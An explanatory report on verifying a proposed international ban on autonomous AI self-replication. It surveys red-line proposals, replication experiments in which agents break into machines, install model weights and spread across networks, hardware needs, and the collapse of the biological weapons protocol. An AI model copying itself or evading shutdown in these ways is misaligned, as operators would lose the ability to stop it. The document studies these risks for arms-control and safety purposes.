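# Could an international ban on autonomous AI replication be verified?

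## What would the ban forbid, and what counts as verifying it?

An AI system replicates autonomously when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without a human approving that copy. Since 2024, groups of scientists, former officials and campaigners have asked governments to forbid this by international agreement. They worry about losing control of such a system, because an operator may have no way to shut down a program that keeps copying itself onto computers the operator cannot find.

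Under a ban, each side would face the old arms control problem of telling whether the others were complying. The closest precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Since 1975 it has banned weapons that draw on a widely used technology, but it has never had a system for checking compliance.

### How an AI system copies itself

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most software agents, is essentially a file of numbers called the model weights. Training produces that file and takes a great deal of hardware and time. Running the trained model to get output, called inference, takes far less hardware, and anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can do it. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

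The file is easy to move. It stores the model's parameters, which are numbers that commonly take up two bytes each. At that size, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. A model with 14 billion takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

Weights do nothing by themselves. To act, a model needs an agent scaffold, an ordinary program that passes the model's text to the computer as commands and feeds the results back. A working copy needs both parts. The process has five steps:

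1. The system obtains the weights. With an open-weight model it can download them from a public site or copy them from the machine it runs on. Otherwise it has to get the file out of the developer's servers.
2. It reaches another machine, by renting one, breaking into one, or using access that somebody has already given it.
3. It gets the model running there. This means moving the files, installing whatever software is missing, starting the model and connecting the scaffold to it.
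4. The copy persists. It keeps running when the original stops, and it keeps its hold on the machine.
5. The copy repeats the process.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. In its experiments at Fudan University, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. The definition requires a running, separate copy with the same functions as the original, on a device to which the system has access. The milestones were getting past the target's login, transferring the code and weights, starting the model, and starting the agent program so that it answered requests. These cover the first three steps of the list. The definition covers persistence only in part, by requiring that the copy not depend on the original to keep running.

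That condition explains why Pan and colleagues mainly tested open-weight models. An agent that relies on a company's model over the internet can copy its scaffold to a hundred machines, but every copy still sends its requests to the company's server, and all of them stop when the company shuts that server down. A treaty would need a rule for this case, which is not replication under the definition above because the model itself stays on the company's server. For closed models, the developer's servers are therefore a place where someone could stop replication and where an inspector could look, but open-weight models have no such place.

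### The proposals and their wording

The first of the two main proposals came out of a meeting of leading AI scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, the second in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the Safe AI Forum, a project of FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and some UK government officials.

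IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, or limits that no AI system should cross. The first, on replication, is that no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and ...". The statement includes both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

The phrase "be able to" matters to verifiers because it limits what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. "Approval and assistance" also matters because it requires both. In the Fudan experiments, researchers told a system to copy itself and it did all the work alone. It had approval but no assistance, so on a literal reading the wording would forbid this. The clause on new systems also covers an AI that trains its own successor, which is a different activity from copying a file and leaves different traces.

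To enforce the ban, the signatories suggested that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers make this case to their own national authorities, while an international body might eventually set standards for verifying how each country applied the rules. Each country would therefore do most of the checking of its own companies.

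The other proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 Nobel and Turing laureates. They urge governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted at the launch that the statement does not specify what the red lines should be, though many of its signatories had also backed the earlier call for a ban on replication.

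The organisers' explanatory notes list replication as one of several examples of red lines, describing a prohibition on developing and deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The notes say the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The organisers want any eventual treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, verification mechanisms that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee them. They suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, as a model for the technical side.

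A third version comes from the World Economic Forum (2025), whose list of things AI systems must not do includes "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". This wording restricts conduct, so it would allow a system that could copy itself but never did, which the other two versions would ban.

No treaty banning autonomous replication exists. The closest to a full text is a non-binding draft treaty on superintelligence, written by private researchers. Despite their headline demand, the organisers of the Global Call hoped only for a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them, by the end of 2026. Diplomats would still have had to write the treaty after either outcome.

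### Where governments stand

Governments have endorsed the idea of red lines more readily than any specific red line. China's premier, Li Qiang, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that AI development needed a red line that nobody may cross (AFP, *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development*, 2024), but he meant a general line to keep the technology beneficial. The UK officials who signed the Beijing statement did not commit their government to anything by signing.

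The United States and China matter most because their companies build most of the leading models. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted nearly identical language from both governments, except that the American text has "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text has "AI". An incident channel could help with a replication ban, since a government that found an escaped system on its networks would want to ask the other side about it quickly, but it doesn't give either side the right to inspect the other's systems.

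Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump afterwards spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said the two men had not discussed what "minimum" meant, if BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has his television interview right. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most definite result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described no means of checking this. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit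 in Miami.

A conference in Geneva that same week showed more clearly how major powers treat binding rules on AI. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms, did not agree to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent negotiations because the convention works by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons and raised procedural objections. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, said Russia alone blocked negotiations. The parties did approve two more years of expert work, in 2027 and 2028,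 on the text of an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

This is imperfect evidence about replication. Armed forces want autonomous weapons, but probably no government wants software spreading across its networks without permission, so the interests that obstructed progress in Geneva may be weaker here. A replication ban also would not have to be negotiated in a forum where any member can block it. The organisers of the Global Call cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which a coalition of smaller states concluded without the largest military powers. But that route suits replication badly, because a treaty without the United States and China would exclude most of the developers and much of the hardware that inspectors would need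 to see.

### Building, releasing, failing to prevent

A treaty would have to distinguish three bans that the texts quoted above conflate. The first would forbid building a system that can replicate. The second would allow such systems but forbid releasing one on purpose. The third would require developers and operators to take proper care, and hold them responsible when their negligence leads to replication. Suppose a company's programming agent copies itself to a rented server in the middle of a long task, and the copy runs for a week before anyone notices. Inspectors would need quite different evidence to decide whether the company had broken each of these rules.

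Under a ban on building, inspectors have to establish what the model can do, and whether it has escaped hardly matters. They need to obtain the model, give it a scaffold and a test machine, and see whether it can copy itself. Success is fairly clear evidence that it can, but they learn much less from a failure, because the result depends on the scaffold and on how hard the testers tried. Pan and colleagues make this criticism of earlier tests in which OpenAI and Google DeepMind found little risk in their own models. The companies did not describe their scaffolds in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the work.

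The larger problem with banning the ability itself is how much the ban would forbid. Copying files, installing software and starting a server are things customers want a programming agent to do. Pan and colleagues used a general-purpose scaffold and models that anyone could already download, so an unknown number of people with copies on their hard drives would have broken a strict ban the day it took effect. The wording of both the Beijing statement and the Global Call points to this ban, which looks the least workable of the three.

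Verifying a ban on deliberate release means establishing what a person did and intended. Testing the model would not show a violation, since having it would be legal. Inspectors would look for evidence in the instructions somebody gave the agent, the account that paid for the first server, the logs of both machines, and perhaps intercepted messages. This is close to a criminal investigation that starts after the release. It is also the ban a government could most easily violate through proxies and then deny, by blaming a criminal group or a careless contractor. In the imagined case, the company has probably not broken this ban unless the inspectors find that an employee told the agent to leave.

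Negligence depends on the precautions a company took. Inspectors would ask who could read the weights, whether the agent could open connections to outside machines, whether anyone reviewed the logs, and how quickly the company acted once it knew of a problem. They could ask all this even if no escape had occurred, so negligence is the only one of the three that lends itself to routine inspection. However, the treaty would have to define proper care in a field where practice changes every few months. Neither an escape nor the absence of one would prove whether a company had complied. The burden of proof in the IDAIS statement fits best here, because a developer that must demonstrate its safeguards produces a file that an inspector can examine.

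A rule that requires developers to take care is hard to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't secure the servers where other people run the model or review their logs. The rule would have to either treat publishing a sufficiently capable model as negligent, which amounts to a ban on publishing such models, or shift the duty of care to everyone who runs one. Governments that see open models as an industrial advantage would resist a ban on publishing, and no inspectorate could cover every user.

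### The biological precedent

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members, now most of the world's states, undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban therefore depends on purpose, and the treaty does not list forbidden equipment such as fermenters, which can make vaccines or weapons. Members must also prevent violations on their own territory, which is something like the duty of care. The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto. From 1995 until talks collapsed in 2001, negotiators worked on a legally binding protocol that would have added declarations and visits.

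The organisers of the Global Call rightly cite the BWC as proof that hostile powers can agree on a ban, but it is also the leading example of a ban agreed without verification. A ban on AI replication would be hard to verify for similar reasons. In both cases, the forbidden thing is small and can multiply from a single sample, the equipment is in ordinary commercial use, and whether an activity is lawful often depends on a purpose or permission that no instrument can measure. AI may be easier to check in one respect, because running a large model requires specialised chips and leaves electronic records, while growing a culture in a flask leaves no such records.

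### Four tests

Verification means gathering evidence about the parties' conduct and judging from it whether they are complying with an agreement. Monitoring is only the first step, gathering the evidence. Good monitoring may not be enough for verification. For example, a system could collect excellent data about chips and electricity that doesn't help determine whether a human approved a copy. No arms-control system gives certainty, so it is more useful to judge a proposal by how well it does on four tests.

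The first test is the chance of detection, which always depends on the size of the breach. Finding a thousand copies in one building is a different task from finding one copy on one rented machine. Repeated inspections improve the odds. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of catching a given violation, ten independent inspections have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and it takes 22 to reach 90 per cent. Real inspections are seldom independent, however, because a method that misses a hidden site in January will probably miss it in June too.

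A verification system should also be judged by its false alarms, which become the main difficulty when violations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitoring system checks a million model start-ups on new machines, ten of which are forbidden. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one lawful start-up in a thousand. It then raises about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real, so an inspector who follows up an alarm has less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a violation. Each mistaken visit costs money, exposes a company's secrets and may amount to one state publicly accusing another. A government that was cheating could also cite the thousand or so false alarms to cast doubt on a real one.

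Verification also has to be judged on speed, by comparing how fast the system detects a breach with how fast the breach does harm. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because turning the material into a bomb takes weeks. Replication could leave less time. Pan and colleagues stopped their trials with the larger models after about two hours, so the successful copies took no longer than that. If the number of copies doubled every week, one copy would become 16 in four weeks. If it doubled every day, one would become 2²⁸, or about 268 million, though suitable machines would run out long before then. The actual rate of spread would depend mostly on how quickly copies could get hold of hardware. Even so, annual declarations and inspections on several weeks' notice are better suited to slower threats.

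The last part of verification is identifying the party responsible. Treaties bind states, and a state can be held responsible only for what others can trace to it. A developer in one country may have published the weights, someone in a second may have started the agent, and the copy may be running in a third, on a server whose owner knows nothing about it. Finding the copy would identify the third country, which is the least responsible. Under a ban on deliberate release, inspectors would then have to trace the copy to the person who started the agent, probably through records that only that person's government could compel anyone to hand over.

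## How far can AI systems replicate today?

Whether inspectors could catch a forbidden copy depends largely on where it can run. A model that needs a hall full of AI chips could run in only a few buildings, which inspectors could watch, but one that fits on a TV box could be in any home. Researchers have tested replication repeatedly since early 2025, but they have always made some part of the task easier than it would be outside the laboratory, and which part has varied between experiments.

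### The tests of 2025

In the Fudan University tests, 11 of 32 systems copied themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The systems copied files, checked which network ports were free, wrote short scripts and read error messages, which are fairly routine tasks for a junior system administrator. Pan and colleagues supplied the device that the systems copied themselves to, so no system had to find or pay for a machine.

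A month later, in April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of the servers that hold them, setting up a copy on new hardware, and persisting there for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The models succeeded on many tasks and were improving rapidly, but the team judged that they did not yet pose a credible threat. The models could rent cloud machines and take weights from weakly protected servers, but they had more trouble passing the identity checks some providers require and setting up copies that kept running.

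The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the replication process. Pan and colleagues tested the middle, where a system that already has its weights and a target machine must get a copy working. RepliBench also covered the beginning and the end, where the models had their main weaknesses. However, RepliBench mostly scored the parts separately, and a model that can do each part separately may still fail to do them all in sequence.

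### Copying by way of a break-in

Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, describes a test in which an agent had to find a weakness in a web application on the target machine, get in, and leave behind a running model with a copy of its own scaffold and instructions, all in a single run. According to The Decoder, nobody told the agent beforehand what the weaknesses were.

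Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts using a single A100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. An earlier Qwen model more than four times the size, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent. In one demonstration the newer model spread from a machine in the United States to others in Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each successful copy took about 50 minutes on average. At that pace a chain of copies could pass through 28 machines in a day, if every attempt succeeded and each copy could find another suitable machine.

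The Decoder reported the study's best-known figure, a rise in the success rate of frontier models (the most capable ones available) from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. It said the researchers connected this with better hacking and coding. Only Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 33 per cent. Both models installed Qwen's weights rather than copying themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers.

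The Beijing statement covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, and Qwen is neither a copy of Opus nor its equal. An AI that breaks into a machine and starts a weaker model there would therefore comply with a literal reading of the statement, even though the weaker model might then copy itself. Palisade Research found that a successful replica could repeat the process against a new target. To close this gap, a treaty would have to cover agents that install any capable model, but that would also include a lot of ordinary server management.

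The conditions of the test favoured the agents. Palisade Research chose targets with known kinds of flaws, which a competent administrator would have fixed, and equipped those targets with chips powerful enough to run the model. It told the agents to replicate and let their commands run without human review. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about an AI getting out of control on its own than about criminals deliberately releasing agents to automate known hacking methods.

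A population of copies can grow even if only 33 per cent of replication attempts succeed. It grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before it stops. That takes just over three attempts per copy at a success rate of 33 per cent, about 17 at 6 per cent, and hardly more than one at 81 per cent. A program loses little when an attempt fails, though each failure gives a defender another chance to notice the program. The number of suitable targets may therefore matter more than the success rate, and an experiment cannot measure that number if its designers supply the targets.

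In June 2026, Guan and colleagues released an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, on an isolated network of 33 hosts. It reached 20.4 hosts on average, or about 62 per cent, and its copies went up to seven generations deep. Seven generations of one copy each would have added only seven machines, so some copies must have produced several others.

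Research on AI worms also suggests where attempts fail. In figures summarised by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, an agent found about 80 per cent of the weaknesses in its surroundings and exploited about 53 per cent of those. Once inside, it replicated 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying the three gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for a full attack. The agent failed most often at breaking in, but the researchers had made copying easier by giving it ready-made tools for that step.

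### Television boxes and an eight-machine network

All of these copies needed a fairly powerful computer. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) argues that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and TV streaming boxes. Zhou and Freeman work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models.

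The researchers began with getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine. This takes many choices about software, versions and settings, and one wrong choice can stop the installation. Ordinary malware handles only the devices its author prepared it for, whereas a language model can read the error messages and try something else. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. The machines ranged from a Jetson Nano, a small board for robotics projects, to a Mac and a high-end gaming card, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Here too, the model was installing something other than itself. Qwen3.5-9B had to get Llama 3.1-8B running, according to another Chinese report, 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026).

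A separate experiment used the television boxes to test whether such hardware could run a larger model at all. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The researchers therefore compressed the model and divided its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, among the boxes. Each box did its share and passed the result to the next.

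The setup worked, producing 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. 差评 explained that most of that time is spent waiting, because each box can start only when the one before it has finished. If an agent needed 100,000 tokens of commands and reasoning to make one copy, the boxes would take about three days to write them, not counting the time to read the other machine's replies. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double its numbers, whereas Palisade Research's agent took 50 minutes to move between data-centre chips.

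Nothing replicated in the television-box experiment, so the researchers tested replication on a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They planted a worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the whole cycle. By 差评's count, 39 of 40 installations succeeded, so the fifth trial must have missed one machine.

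Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 again installed Llama 3.1-8B. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server throughout because the imitation devices were too small for it.

Zhou and Freeman also let small models leave notes for the copies that came after them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The weights do not have to change, because what earlier copies learned is stored in a text file that is copied with them. An inspector who tests a fresh copy of a model, as a ban on building replicators would require, could therefore underestimate what copies a few generations later can do.

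### What the critics dispute

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the claim on X. Nolan reported his objections that Anthropic's own test software had started the AI programs, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines had deliberately been left without a login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote, and he thought it still did not support the headline. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) recorded similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

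Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this. They called the result an upper bound on real-world success because the machines had no login. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Kurtzer is right that a program spreading on instruction is little evidence of whether one would ever spread unprompted. This objection matters little for a ban on deliberate release, because anyone who deliberately released a replicator would also start the program and tell it to spread. It matters more under a negligence rule, because if agents never copied themselves without being told to, a company that gave its agents sensible instructions would have little to guard against. None of these experiments measured how often agents copy themselves unprompted.

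The success rate can fairly be criticized for leaving out the step of obtaining a login. Palisade Research's agents did have to break in, and often succeeded, but the researchers had chosen the flaws in the target machines. Multiplying one study's break-in rate by the other's installation rate would not give a sound forecast, because the targets were different and neither study sampled the machines actually connected to the internet.

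The Dispute Index listed the separate server among the study's stated limits. That server seems the most serious problem with calling the result self-replication, because the model that did the work never left it. Switching it off would have stopped the spread, just as it would for an agent that depends on a company's hosted model. Up to eight machines would still have been running a small model, with nothing to direct it.

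Despite the criticism, the study supports three useful findings that are narrower than its headline claim. Getting a model to work on an unfamiliar machine used to take a person with some skill, but a 9-billion-parameter model can now do it on most of the hardware that Anthropic tried. A mid-sized model can run, very slowly, on equipment that costs less than a laptop. At least one model that anyone can download can keep repeating the whole sequence across a network if nothing blocks it. Anthropic showed each of these with a different model, and no single model in the study did all three.

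### The forecast for small models

According to 爱范儿, the remaining gap depends on how large a model the boxes can hold and how capable a model must be to complete the whole sequence. Even a group of linked boxes with 4 gigabytes each can hold a model of only about 30 billion parameters. In October 2026, the models that could complete the sequence were too big to fit.

The ceiling stays roughly the same as long as people keep the same devices, but small models keep improving. Zhou and Freeman found that small models had been gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If that continues, a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may become possible soon afterwards. The forecast implies that small models were about three points behind GLM-5.2 when the study appeared in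 mid-October, since they would gain about that much by the end of December.

The date is a rough estimate, as the researchers said. The index measures general ability, and two models with the same score may differ in how well they recover from an error late in a long installation. Matching GLM-5.2 would also mean passing only the simplified test, which left out logins. GLM-5.2 passed it from a proper server, whereas a small replicator on television boxes would have to do the same work at a fraction of a token per second, and could be interrupted whenever someone unplugged a box.

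As of early December 2026, the forecast is still open. To settle it, someone would need to repeat the eight-machine trial with a newer model of at most 30 billion parameters, preferably running on the devices themselves. A high score on the index would not be enough.

Palisade Research's results from May suggest the forecast is already out of date for better hardware. Its 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is below the 30-billion line, broke into machines and copied its own weights and scaffold in a third of attempts. Zhou and Freeman's prediction concerns cheap devices, so these results don't contradict it. But a rented A100 is ordinary equipment, and small models could already replicate on machines of that class, in favourable conditions, five months before Anthropic's study.

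### How much hardware a copy needs

A 26-billion-parameter model takes up 52 gigabytes at the usual two bytes, or 16 bits, per parameter. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each, a process called quantisation, reduces this to 13 gigabytes with some loss of accuracy. Split across 15 boxes, the compressed model takes up less than a gigabyte on each, which leaves room for the operating system and the working memory that any model needs while it runs.

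These figures are minimums. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the single-board computer that controls some of the devices in his home. A billion parameters at 4 bits each should take up only 500 megabytes, but the 4-bit file came to 768. His trial also illustrates that a model needs a minimum level of ability to replicate. He gave the model three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then it switched on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model that makes this kind of mistake would not be able to install software on a stranger's router.

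Slightly larger models run comfortably on similar equipment. Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, tested Gemma 4 E2B, with roughly 2 billion parameters in active use, on its Raspberry Pi 5. The model needed at most 1.4 gigabytes of memory and produced 9 tokens a second, about 23 times as fast as the larger Gemma on the television boxes. Splitting a model across many devices gets around the memory limit but makes the model much slower.

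The largest models would be harder than small ones to steal and run unnoticed. Nolan reported that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres. At 16 bits, the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 10,000 gigabytes and fill 125 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 22 hours. Quantising the weights to 4 bits would cut this to 32 chips and under six hours. A large data centre might still have that many chips and that much bandwidth to spare.

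For each model size, the table shows the replication results and the minimum memory needed to hold the weights alone. "Chip" means a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold a copy | Replication results | What a monitor would have to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 billion | 2–4 GB | 0.5–1 GB | A single-board computer | None; Saxton's model failed at simpler tasks | Household devices |
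| 8–9 billion | 16–18 GB | 4–4.5 GB | A laptop | Zhou and Freeman: installed another model on 8 of 9 hardware types | Home computers |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB | A good personal computer | Pan and colleagues: smallest model to copy itself | Home computers |
| 26–27 billion | 52–54 GB | 13–13.5 GB | One chip, or 15 television boxes | Palisade Research: copied itself in 33% of attempts, on one chip | Single rented chips, powerful home computers and groups of cheap devices |
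| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | One chip at 4 bits, four at 16 | Palisade Research: copied itself in 6–19% of attempts | Small servers, including rented ones |
| 5 trillion | 10,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 32 chips at 4 bits, 125 at 16 | No test copied weights of this size | Data centres |

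## Why did the biological weapons protocol collapse?

Small AI models can already run on ordinary computers, and there are too many of those for any inspectorate to count, let alone visit. Diplomats had a similar problem with laboratories and fermenters when they tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention between 1995 and 2001. They had a complete draft of the protocol when the United States rejected it in 2001. Some of the reasons were specific to biology or to the politics of that year, but others would be obstacles to any ban on a technology with peaceful uses.

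### A treaty without inspectors

Britain's early drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) gave the UN Secretary-General a role in investigating alleged breaches. *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001) reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed this role in private talks in 1971, along with the explicit ban on using the weapons and every mention of research. Sims, an international relations scholar at the London School of Economics, attributes the cuts to haste, because President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted the treaty settled so that they could finish SALT I, a nuclear arms agreement with Moscow. The Soviet Union also refused on-site inspections in those years, and the United States had already renounced its own biological weapons.

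Under the finished treaty, a state that suspects another of a violation can only consult other members under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

The United States tried Article V after anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story. The US government did not believe it, because defectors' evidence pointed to the lung disease caused by inhaling spores. American diplomats had raised the matter three times by 1981. They could also have called a meeting of experts from all the member states, an option the members had agreed on in 1980, but they never did. Cuba was the first to call one, in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest.

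Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, states take complaints to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Sweden and other neutral states wanted the veto to apply only after fact-finding, but they did not succeed. No state used the procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's request for an inquiry, with only Russia and China voting in favour.

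### What the experts concluded

In 1991, several governments wanted to start negotiating inspections. The United States blocked negotiations because it thought no international system could verify the treaty, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004). Ward was deputy head of the American delegation to the later talks. The United States agreed only to a technical study by government scientists, known as VEREX, short for "verification experts".

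The group, led by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, examined 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993. Some can be done from a distance, such as reading a country's scientific publications, collecting data on its equipment trade, requiring declarations, and watching sites by satellite. Others require people on site to interview staff, inspect equipment, audit records, take samples, or leave instruments running.

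For each measure, the experts asked how much information it would provide, whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, how much money it would cost, and what secrets it would expose. They concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying. A sample may contain anthrax because the laboratory makes a vaccine, and accounts that look orderly may be false. Some combinations would work better because inspectors could check one kind of information against another. For instance, if a company declares how much vaccine it makes, inspectors can compare the figure with the size of its fermenters, its purchases of nutrients and its sales.

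The experts judged that the measures could raise confidence in compliance to varying degrees, but they did not establish that any combination would reliably catch a violator. Ward calls the results "vague and inconclusive", while supporters of inspections treated them as a foundation to build on. Both readings are reasonable, because the study found that combinations help but did not measure how much.

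### Six years of brackets

The Clinton administration shared its predecessor's doubts about verification but, according to Ward, thought greater openness about biological work could still deter violations. With American support, a special conference in September 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members of the convention, to negotiate a binding agreement.

The group's mandate was to "strengthen the effectiveness and improve the implementation" of the convention. It covered the measures to promote compliance and the expanded exchange of information that Western states wanted. Russia insisted on adding definitions and "objective criteria", and developing countries insisted on adding Article X of the convention, which promises trade and scientific cooperation for peaceful purposes. Ward thinks this mandate doomed the talks from the start, because each camp could withhold its consent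 until it got its own part.

About 55 states took part regularly. From 1997 they worked on a "rolling text", with square brackets around disputed passages. It had around 1,400 brackets by the spring of 2001, according to Rissanen's report from Geneva, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001). On 30 March, Tóth, who also chaired this group, tried to break the deadlock by issuing a complete text of his own. It offered a compromise on every open question, and he told the delegations that he had meant to make all of them unhappy.

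### How the composite text would have worked

Tóth's composite text would have created an organisation of about 250 people to run the system, with an Executive Council of 51 elected member states to make the contentious decisions. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* describes the system's procedures, which began with paperwork and could end with an on-site inspection.

The protocol would have required every state to declare certain facilities by 30 April each year, including all maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous germs. A laboratory one containment level lower would have had to be declared only if it exceeded 100 square metres and did particular kinds of work, such as producing vaccines or genetically modifying an agent on the protocol's list (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The Composite Protocol Text*, 2001). States would also have had to declare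 specified work with listed agents, certain production plants and laboratories that contain plant diseases.

States would have summarised their whole biodefence programme (research on protection against biological weapons) but given details only of the larger sites, with a usual threshold of 15 staff. A state that did not submit its declarations would eventually have lost its vote, its right to sit on the council, or its access to other states' declarations.

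The organisation would then have chosen declared facilities at random for "transparency visits". A state would have had 14 days' notice of a visit by up to four people, who could look only at what the host agreed to show them. The host would also have operated the cameras. If the host refused a request for access or information, the visitors could not comment on the refusal in their report, a concession that Rissanen noted had frustrated some delegations.

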